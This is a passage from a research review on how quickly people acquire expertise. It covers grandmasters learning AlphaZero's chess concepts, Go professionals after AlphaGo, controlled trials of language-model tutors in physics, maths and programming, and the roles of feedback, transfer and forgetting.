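| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The 2025 version lists the fourth grandmaster's last score as 7 of 15, but the 6% gain it reports for that player fits 7 of 16. The difference hardly affects the total.

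The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of the error due to chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Given those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance is still an unlikely explanation, but much more plausible than the published figure suggests.

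Also, the player who improved the most had solved nothing in the first phase. A score of zero can only stay the same or rise, so part of this gain may be recovery from a bad day.

### One concept learned and one not

The 2025 version describes a concept on which a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The resulting position matches the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is one square further forward.

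That small change matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Because the pawn has moved, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". In both puzzles, White moves a piece to a better square and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also compared the concept with ones people had already labelled and found it was linked to gaining space on the board and recapturing material.

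The grandmaster's result for this concept is weak evidence of learning. A player who learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance of solving any puzzle would have a 20% chance of solving none of the first four and a 41% chance of solving at least two of the next four. Both would happen about 8% of the time. The combined result for all the concepts is better evidence.

The preprint also describes a concept that the grandmasters did not learn. It was roughly to value space above material, which means giving up a pawn or a piece for room to move one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. Every grandmaster already knows that this trade can be worth making. They would have to learn when AlphaZero makes it, and no fixed number of extra squares makes up for a lost pawn. Four positions in which the trade works may be too few to show when to avoid it.

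The concept may also have been teachable, and this grandmaster may have had hard puzzles in the last phase. Each player studied different concepts, so nobody can tell whether a concept was difficult in general or only for the player who studied it. Schut and colleagues accepted this limitation because they didn't know in advance which concepts people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

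The lesson could have been better, because the grandmasters never saw labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. The negotiation students benefited from comparing two cases of the same strategy, but a grandmaster with a mixed set of 12 puzzles would have had to work out which ones belonged together before comparing them.

### What else could explain the gains

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the tests before and after the teaching, so they did not choose easier ones for the second test. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other. A comparison group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have shown how much scores change anyway.

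An even better comparison group would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, because the grandmasters may have learned mainly to expect a strange answer. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising retreats and sacrifices will probably look harder for another one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2025 version, though they think it affects top players less because they already search for unusual ideas. The researchers had included this control in their experiments with networks, where student networks trained on random positions also improved, but by less.

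The scoring also counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is so much stronger than the players that its moves are a reasonable standard, but the score measures how well a grandmaster predicts those moves, not how well the grandmaster plays. A player who switched from one sound plan to another would gain a point if the second plan was AlphaZero's. The study did not test whether the players' results in real games improved, or whether they could still solve such puzzles a month later.

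Finally, these learners were about as well prepared as any human can be. They had studied chess for years before the 20-minute lesson. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only top players could learn something beyond current human knowledge of chess. They think other learners may need something different from solved examples. The study therefore provides little evidence about how long an ordinary club player would need.

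The 2025 version adds no new players. It calls the experiment a proof of concept and says statistical conclusions would need a larger study. AlphaZero's code and the individual players' answers remain private, but the puzzles are public, so another team could give them to more players and add a control group, which the experiment lacked.

The grandmasters' comments are some evidence that they understood AlphaZero's solutions. They described moves as "clever" and "something new", and could explain what a plan was for. But following a solution is easier than finding the next one. Even after seeing AlphaZero's answer, one grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

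### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that seemed to violate tradition. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the most famous of them, move 37 of the second game. Comparable programs became publicly available in 2017, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes them as now ubiquitous in serious study.

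*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It found that players made better decisions after such programs arrived.

The review *Computers and chess masters* cites a separate study by Choi and colleagues that measured the gain. The quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones, either because they learned faster or because they used the programs more.

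An improvement of two percentage points matters because a Go player makes a hundred or more moves in a long game, and these players were already professionals whose moves had barely improved before. They were still far weaker than the programs. According to *Opening strategies*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, the best human in history would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

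The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since other things in professional Go may also have changed in 2017. The same review describes a natural experiment involving players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs. Unlike their peers, they did not improve significantly. This supports the idea that access to the programs caused the improvement, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

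The quality of Go players' moves rose when they got a program of their own, not when AlphaGo won its famous match. With a program at home, a player can try a move, see the reply and find out why the move fails. The chess grandmasters saw AlphaZero's plan but couldn't test their own plans against it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players do this in future studies.

### Understanding or imitation

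A Go player could improve by learning why a program's moves work, or by memorising them. Go players' moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning* suggests that players copy programs' solutions and pass them on.

Shin and colleagues emphasise that Go players also made more moves with no precedent in the historical record, and that the improvement in their decisions was associated with this novelty. According to a news report relayed on a Go forum as *AI makes humans better*, 62% of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88% in 2018. In *Unleashing human potential*, an article for his university, Shin argues that AI can prompt people to break away from traditional strategies.

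A move that is new to human Go can still be copied from a program the player consulted the night before, so we would expect imitation to produce new moves too, at least at first. *Opening strategies* describes an increase in innovation in openings, which are the easiest part of the game to prepare in advance and repeat from memory.

A better test would measure how well players do after an opponent leaves the lines they have studied. Memorised sequences no longer help at that point, but players who have understood the idea should still play better than before. The AlphaZero study came closer to this test than the Go records do, because its final puzzles were new to the players.

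Players probably both copy moves and learn the concepts behind them. A professional may begin by copying an opening move, lose a few games with it and gradually work out what it is for. Copying is enough to win a game if the same position comes up again, but it helps much less in judging an unfamiliar position, which is what a concept is supposed to make possible.

### Teaching concepts from language models

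AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters examples. Because a language model can also describe a concept, answer questions about it and set exercises, researchers have proposed more ambitious lessons.

*Neologism Learning* describes a method that gives a language model new words for particular concepts. Researchers can then use a word to steer the model's answers, and ask the model to define it in ordinary language. This may help with a problem Schut and colleagues ran into with chess, which is that describing a new concept in existing words makes it sound like an existing idea. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

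A model's description of its own concept could be fluent but wrong, though, so the learner needs a way to check it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test in which the learner predicts whether the concept applies to new cases, and researchers compare those predictions with what the model computes.

In the paper's example, a person wants to understand what a model counts as a good answer. They learn through conversation with the model that it favours flowery language, then sort new answers by whether the model would rate them highly. To teach a superhuman chess concept, the model might give examples, write quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding, and finally ask whether the concept is present in positions the person has not seen.

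A sorting test would improve on the AlphaZero study by including positions where a concept doesn't apply as well as positions where it does. The grandmasters saw only positions where the concept applied, so their scores could not show whether they would recognise one where it didn't.

A person could learn to predict a machine's choices without learning anything true about the subject. Someone who correctly predicts that a model will choose flowery answers has learned about the model, not about good writing. In chess and Go, game results provide some check on whether the machine's choices are right. Without such a check, a learner who picks up a machine's concept may also pick up its mistakes.

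## Adults taught by language-model tutors

Researchers have tested language models far more often as teachers of ordinary subjects, such as introductory physics and programming, than as teachers of their own concepts. People can solve problems with a chatbot that they could not solve alone, so a score earned with its help is weak evidence of what they have learned. The most important trials took the chatbot away before the final test.

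### Twice the gain in a Harvard physics course

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor on 194 Harvard students taking introductory physics. Over two consecutive weeks, the students had a lesson on surface tension and another on fluid flow. The researchers randomly assigned which lesson each student took in class and which they took in their room with the tutor.

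*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), an article in the university's own Harvard Gazette, reports that students averaged 4.4 points on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. It also reports that they gained about twice as much from the AI lesson, which implies that they started at about 2.8 points and gained about 1.6 with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Students also finished sooner with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class, according to Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*.

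The tutor ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, but Kestin's team planned its lessons closely. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the team gave it the correct solutions and told it to keep its answers short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The classes were a demanding comparison because students spent them solving the same problems in groups, with feedback from an instructor.

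But students using the tutor could also go at their own pace, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the conversation. The students took the test straight after a single lesson. Neither account specifies whether they could consult the tutor during the test, although someone supervised the home sessions over Zoom. When Kestin later tried the tutor on homework, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

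### Better practice and worse test scores in Turkey

A larger trial in the same term had a very different result. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. The learners were teenagers, but the trial is among the clearest comparisons of performance with and without help. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions.

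Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot and some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, while the rest practised without AI. All of them then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives these results, relative to pupils who practised without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
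|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave only hints | 127% more | About the same |

The abstract reproduced in *Generative AI can harm learning* concludes that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Ranking the three groups by their practice results alone would have given the wrong order for how much they learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI also overestimated their own learning.

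### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar comparison with working adults. They asked 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, which requires concepts that ordinary Python programming does not.

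The programmers had up to 35 minutes for the task. A randomly chosen half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Immediately afterwards, all the programmers took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74 in favour of working without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them.

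Programmers who used the AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. This probably understates how much the assistant helped with the work, since four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant:

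| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

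The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who worked without AI. So some people used the assistant without learning less, but they didn't clearly learn more. Participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. These conditions closely resemble a deadline at work but do little to encourage study, so the experiment was not a trial of a tutor. Its result is a warning to employers who expect people to learn a new subject while AI helps them with the job.

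### Making the learner answer first

The most likely explanation for these results is that people learn a step by attempting it and finding out whether they were right. If a chatbot supplies the step, their output rises, but they practise less than someone who struggles with the same problem alone. A tutor that makes learners answer before it helps could in principle raise both output and learning.

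In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) studied language-model tutoring with 400 American adults, about 40 years old on average, who had failed to write an equation for a fencing problem. One of their three practice problems involved a rectangular yard with sides x and y, 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one of the x sides. One participant left out a whole side and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor, based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the total, and later whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 without being told the answer.

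The other participants did not have this conversation. After each attempt, they saw the correct equation alone, with a standard explanation, or with a standard explanation and a few sentences from the same model about their mistake.

On harder versions of the three problems, people who had talked with the tutor scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read explanations, a barely statistically significant difference with an effect size of 0.24. They did no better on problems that required more than the practised skills. Explanations tailored to people's mistakes helped no more than standard ones, and neither kind was clearly better than seeing the correct equation.

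This is modest support for making learners answer first, but people who conversed with the tutor spent 13.3 minutes on the three problems, compared with about seven minutes in the other groups. Someone who saw only the correct equations could probably have practised on six problems in that time, and nobody tested whether that would teach more than three problems with a tutor. The tutored group found the session less frustrating, which would matter in a longer course that people can abandon.

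Withholding answers is evidently not enough by itself. Pupils in Turkey who used the hint-only chatbot solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils who practised without AI, but learned no more. The hints may have spared them most of the difficult thinking. Asher and colleagues point out that many chatbots also let students ask for help before trying a problem, and do nothing for students who make a mistake and don't ask.

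*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a German trial in which 334 university students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for 10 minutes before using the tutor. All the students then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

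Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above the textbook group. Those who had to read before using the tutor scored only 0.13 above it, which could easily be chance, although the researchers had expected them to do best. The difference between the two tutored groups was uncertain (p = 0.07), but there was no sign that early access did harm.

These students were reading, so they had no problem for the tutor to solve for them. They could ask what a sentence meant, but they still had to understand the answer to do well on the test. Reading a page alone is also different from attempting a question. The trial is therefore a reason to let learners use a tutor while they read, and it conflicts little with the evidence that a chatbot can undermine their practice. The benefit went mainly to students who had scored poorly on an earlier test and to those who said they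 were not prone to procrastinate.

### An hour with a machine or a human tutor

The largest recent trial, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), compared AI tutors with expert human tutors. Its 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, answered questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Each student took a test, reviewed their mistakes for five minutes, and then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. They then took a second test, with new questions and no help.

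Students with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27. The standard deviation of these gains, calculated from the study's figures, is about 16 points, so the effect size is a little under 0.4. That is close to the average for human tutoring of schoolchildren in the reviews described earlier, and well below the two standard deviations Bloom reported.

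Students with human tutors scored about half a point higher than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough that Northcutt and colleagues called the two equivalent. They could show equivalence on the mathematical questions but not on the verbal ones. After they accounted for students sharing a tutor, they had very little independent information about human tutoring, which suggests that a few tutors did much of the teaching. Several of the researchers also work for Handshake AI, which has a commercial interest in AI.

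Watching unrelated videos is a weak comparison because it involves no studying. Fischer and colleagues' textbook group is a better comparison for measuring what a tutor adds, because it studied for as long as the tutored groups. Compared with that group, the average effect of tutoring was 0.23.

The cheapest AI tutor, a small Google model called Gemma 4 31B, cost about seven cents a session, while an hour with a human tutor costs $75 at market rates. Northcutt and colleagues put the cost of each percentage point gained at half a cent for Gemma and $4.81 for a human. The $4.81 figure implies that students with human tutors gained about 16 points in total, more than twice those tutors' lead over the videos. The students who watched videos must therefore have improved by about nine points, presumably from reviewing their mistakes and taking a similar test again.

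### Newer models have not clearly taught more

Many of these results come from old models. Bastani and Fischer used GPT-4, and Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o. *StudentBench* included much newer systems, such as GPT-5.5 Pro. Models now improve faster than researchers can finish trials. Northcutt and colleagues note that Google's Flash models rose from 76% to 89% on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, between May and September 2026. Asher and colleagues used the version that scored 76%.

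A stronger model might not have changed the results. In *StudentBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost, and even Gemma was statistically equivalent to a human tutor. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines earlier studies, also found no significant difference between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, and suggests that the teaching tasks rarely needed the newer model's abilities.

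In 2023, Kestin's team had to give GPT-4 the solutions to first-year physics problems. A model that gets graduate-level problems right could teach advanced material that GPT-4 could not. But a more capable model can also do more of the learner's work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from assistants that write code without being asked detailed questions, because some of their participants seemed to learn while deciding what to ask.

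### Months later

Most of these trials tested people within minutes of the lesson. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that only 34 measured any later result for the learner. There was even less evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

The longer trials have mostly tested students at the end of a course rather than after a gap. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes one by Pankiewicz and Baker, in which 248 programming students took tests two months apart. In between, some of them received explanations of their programming errors from GPT-4o. Those students had no such help on the final test but still finished it in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others. This shows that they had not become dependent on the explanations, but not how much they would remember after two months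 without practice.

*Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduate statistics, hints that an early lead may shrink. Students who had used a language model in a guided way scored 23 percentage points higher on a quiz taken without help than those who had not used one. On the final exam the gap was 14 points, with enough uncertainty that it could have been zero. The researchers grouped students by what they actually did, so the guided group may simply have contained better students.

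A tutor can help over months only if learners keep using it. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, a tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 American middle schools. Nearly every pupil tried it, but they used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. It raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises do without AI. Adults who need a skill for work might use a tutor more, though many of the busy programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial finished the task the quickest way they could.

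Some of the benefit over a longer course may come from choosing what learners practise rather than from talking to them. Adak and colleagues cite a five-month high school trial in which students did better on an unaided final exam when software chose their problems based on their performance than when they followed a fixed order. Older tutoring systems also chose problems this way, but only 20 of the 88 studies in the review used a tutor with an explicit model of what the learner knew.

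### No trial has taken adults to expert level

No published trial appears to have used a language-model tutor to bring adults up to the level of experienced practitioners. The closest trials taught professional skills, but not to a professional standard. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* combines three randomised trials in which 281 medical students learned simulated surgical tasks from an automated coach (not always a language model), a human expert or neither. In one trial, students taught by the coach did as well as those taught by the human expert, and in another they did better. None of the students had operated before, so the trials compared ways of teaching beginners.

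The best evidence about very skilled people is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for competitions, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records suggested that AI was doing the work tended to improve more slowly. The researchers found no such relationship among users who had qualified for elite contests, where AI is banned.

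The researchers suggest that this is because qualifying depends on what people can do without AI. Programmers who use AI to add to their practice can still qualify, while those who use it instead of practising tend not to. Consistent with this, among people who started in the AI era and reached the ICPC, a university programming contest, those whose practice records shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to perform better without AI. But these are only correlations, and Codeforces does not stop people from using AI in its contests, so some of the improvement it records may come from the AI rather than the programmers.

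Employers will also have difficulty telling how much their staff have learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can easily measure what people produce with AI, but rarely measure what they could do without it. A firm could give its staff a language-model tutor, see their output rise for a year and still not know whether any of them had become an expert.

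## What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

In the cases so far, people took from a minute to more than 10,000 hours to learn what researchers tested. The table lists the cases roughly from slowest to fastest.

| What people learned | Learners | Time | Standard or comparison | Test of transfer | Test of retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, to master level | Players in Buenos Aires | 11,053 hours on average | Rating of 2200 | Games against new opponents | None |
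| Violin | Best students at a Berlin academy | 7,410 hours alone by age 18 | Professors' nominations | None | None |
| Sexing live chicks | Professional sexers | 2.4 months, then about three years | 95%, then 99.4% accuracy | New chicks every day | None |
| Arabic | US diplomats | 2,200 class hours | Level 3 | Unfamiliar topics | None reported |
| Repairing ships' networks (Digital Tutor) | Navy recruits | 16 weeks | Technicians with 9.6 years' experience | Faults based on ships' requests for help | Within about a month |
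| Spanish | US diplomats | 600 class hours | Level 3 | Unfamiliar topics | None reported |
| Finding test-station faults (SHERLOCK) | Technicians with over two years' experience | 20–25 hours | Technicians with about ten years' experience | An unfamiliar machine | Five to six months |
| Underwater sound (IMAT) | Sonar operators | Two days | Submarines without IMAT | Trial at sea | None reported |
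| Probability or cartography | Tutored schoolchildren | About seven hours | A conventional class | Little | None |
| Lumbar puncture | First-year residents | Three hours | Experts' pass mark | None | None reported |
| Reading ECGs | Medical students and residents | 46–88 minutes | Their own earlier scores | New tracings | About 11 months |
| Forecasting | Volunteers | Up to an hour | Untrained forecasters | New questions | About nine months |
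| Exam questions, with an AI tutor | Students | One hour | Expert human tutors | New questions of the same kind | None |
| Physics, with an AI tutor | Harvard students | 49 minutes | The same lesson in class | Unclear | None |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Four grandmasters | 15–20 minutes per concept | AlphaZero's moves | New puzzles | None |
| A negotiation strategy | Business students | One short exercise | Students who did not compare the cases | A new setting | None |
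| Sexing chicks from photographs | Beginners | One minute | Professionals, on the same photographs | None | None |

How fast a case looks depends partly on whom the learners are compared with. If the Navy's recruits trained five days a week, their 16 weeks came to 640 hours, slightly more than a diplomat needs for Spanish. The Digital Tutor looks fast mainly because evaluators compared its graduates with people who had nine years' experience. Nobody has compared FSI's graduates with people who spent nine years picking up Spanish at work.

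### Regular environments and fast feedback

Some judgements can't be learned from experience at any speed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that people develop sound intuitions only when the situation contains reliable clues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying professionals' mistakes, and Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick judgements were usually good, so their agreement carries some weight.

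A burning building probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander can learn them. Public information probably contains no signs of where a share price is heading, because traders would already have acted on them. The signs don't have to be certain, though. Poker players can learn to make better bets even though they will lose many of them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

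Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices, for example, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. They think most professions are mixed in this way, and that professionals' confidence is a poor guide to which of their judgements to trust.

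A regular environment makes learning possible but does not make it fast. The rules of chess never change, and players find out whether they won, yet becoming a master took thousands of hours. Regularity may better explain why some lessons achieve little than why others work quickly. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as practically impossible. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions were about the coming months, which are somewhat more predictable, and its training improved scores only modestly.

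Even that gain may have come from consistency rather than insight. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test. On new patients, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, evidently because the models applied the same rule every time. People can therefore improve at a noisy task without learning any new clues.

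Feedback explains more of the differences in speed, but not all of them. Nearly all the neurology residents failed the lumbar puncture test after years of experience with little correction, and Anania's mastery classes learned much more than classes without corrective help. But the beginners who sorted chick photographs learned from a printed sheet, without feedback. Teachers correct military language students for hours every day, and the students still need many months.

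### How much there is to learn

The fastest and slowest cases in the table fit well with the idea that learning takes longer when there are more separate things to learn. The chick photographs needed one rule, while a chess master may know tens of thousands of patterns. The ECG module also fits, since the medical students learned to recognise 15 diagnoses in 88 minutes, or about six minutes each.

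But researchers have no common unit for counting concepts. A chess master's 50,000 patterns would take 5,000 hours to learn at six minutes each, which is within the range players in Buenos Aires reported, but 111 hours at eight seconds each. Six minutes is probably too long for a chess pattern, since a diagnosis is much more complicated than a cluster of pieces, but we can still learn little from a count of concepts without knowing how big each one is.

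Learning time also depends on the accuracy required. Professional chick sexers needed almost three years to improve from 95% accuracy to their best. They spent some of that time learning additional, rare types of chick, but probably spent some of it learning to apply the same rule more reliably.

### How much the learner already knows

FSI's times for Spanish and Arabic are the best evidence that prior knowledge matters. Many of the short lessons also relied on years of earlier learning that the times in the table leave out. The medical students already knew how the heart works, and the technicians already knew their test stations.

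The Digital Tutor's recruits are an exception, since they had no background in networks. The chick-sexing beginners are a less clear exception, because they already knew the difference between round and pointed and only had to learn where to look. Almost any case of quick learning can be explained afterwards by something the learners already knew. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure learners' knowledge before the lesson and predict who will learn fastest.

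People are not very good at guessing which knowledge will help. Hoffman and colleagues describe a study in which Americans driving in Britain mostly talked about how hard it was, although their measured performance showed that their driving experience at home had helped. By contrast, people who had practised 100 times with one in-car navigation system were only slightly quicker to learn another, probably because the controls and displays were different.

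### A teacher who can say what matters

A teacher who knows what to look for can save learners a long search, but experts sometimes can't explain what they look for. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of clues, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the clues with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training course.

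Kahneman and Klein don't report how much sooner new nurses learned to spot infections after taking the course. But some of these clues were not in textbooks, so before the course a new nurse would have had to discover them in patients or hear about them from a colleague.

This explanation fits most of the fast cases, including SHERLOCK, whose developers spent years finding out how experts choose their next step. It also fits the Digital Tutor's weak results in security, the one topic without a good tutor to copy. AlphaZero's concepts are a partial exception, since the grandmasters improved a little even though nobody could state the concepts. Having a knowledgeable teacher is not enough. Nearly all the teachers at DLIFLC, a language school, are native speakers, and many of their students still miss the pass mark.

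### What carries over to new problems

Some cases look fast because the test closely matched the lesson. In the chick-sexing experiment, for example, the researchers had worked out the rule from the test photographs. We therefore need to know how far training usually carries over to different problems.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike theorized that one skill helps with another only as far as the two have parts in common. The research that Hoffman and colleagues review mostly supports a cautious view of how well skills transfer. Expert judges of pigs, for instance, were not expert judges of cattle. Cooks who could easily convert a recipe for 12 people into one for six had trouble using the same arithmetic to convert the prices of meals. But Hoffman and colleagues did not combine the studies statistically, so we can't estimate the average amount of transfer from their review.

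Varied practice can help. In one experiment, children who practised throwing beanbags from several distances did better at a middle distance than children who had practised only at that distance. Variety may also explain why SHERLOCK's trainees, who had worked through 34 different problems, did fairly well on a machine they had never seen.

Scores during training can be a poor guide to transfer. In an experiment on searching luggage for weapons, the participants who trained themselves scored lowest in training and highest on the later test.

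### What people forget

Most of the experiments on short lessons tested people the same day. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles on how much people forget when they stop using a skill. The average loss was about 0.95 standard deviations, which would take an average learner down to about the 17th percentile of scores at the end of training.

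People lost more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). They also seemed to lose much more when the later test's conditions differed from those in training (2.07 compared with 0.94). The size of the higher figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four results, involving 98 people. If people do lose more when conditions change, a learner who passes a classroom test may do considerably worse at work a few months later.

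In these averages, the loss does not increase steadily with the length of the gap. It was 1.52 in studies with a gap of one to two weeks, but 0.65 in those with a gap of one to three months. People presumably don't recover a skill by waiting longer, so the difference probably arises because the studies used different tasks. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments, and only three results came from gaps of more than a year.

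*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, covering 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who did not use a skill lost half their initial gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months.

The medical students who learned to read ECGs seem to have done better than this. At their rate of forgetting, half of the 35-point gain would remain after about 16 months. But they were still in medical school and probably saw some ECGs in the meantime.

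Reviewers disagree about how much people retain better if they keep practising after reaching the standard. Hoffman and colleagues call this extra practice the main influence on retention. Arthur and colleagues found that it made little difference, but only 30 of their results reported it, and the amounts were similar. If extra practice does help, a short lesson that stops as soon as people pass will save less time than it seems to, because they will need refresher training sooner.

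### Selection of learners

Selection is a weaker explanation for speed, because the slow cases also involve selected groups. DLIFLC uses aptitude tests, the Berlin academy had entrance standards, and the chess average includes only people who became masters. The Digital Tutor's recruits were above average in ability, but so were the Navy's classroom students, who did much worse.

Selection probably still affects the results within each case. The players in Buenos Aires differed widely, so an unusually able group could make an ordinary course look very good unless researchers compare that group with an equally able one.

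### Real and apparent compression

Training can shorten the path to expertise by cutting out time when people learn nothing. Hoffman and colleagues describe an exercise for workers at a biotechnology company that shortened a process such as growing bacteria, which might take a month, to 20 minutes. Teams of 20 to 25 first tried to fill customers' orders using their normal methods, and soon ran into trouble. They then discussed what had gone wrong and tried a slightly different version. The worst team on the second attempt did better than the best team on the first.

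A year later, the company was using the teams' ideas and had cleared a backlog that had at times delayed $800,000 of orders a day. The account mentions no comparison group, and people would have improved somewhat just from repeating the exercise. But the time saved was real, because people learned nothing from the month of waiting.

A course can also look faster than it is if it aims at a narrower target or if the comparison group is weak. Most of the fast cases combine a real saving with something that exaggerates it:

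| Case | What the training probably saved | What makes the saving look larger |
|---|---|---|
| SHERLOCK | Waiting for test stations to break | The comparison group got almost no practice on these faults |
| Digital Tutor | Years of meeting instructive problems at random | The test used problems that ships' technicians had failed to solve |
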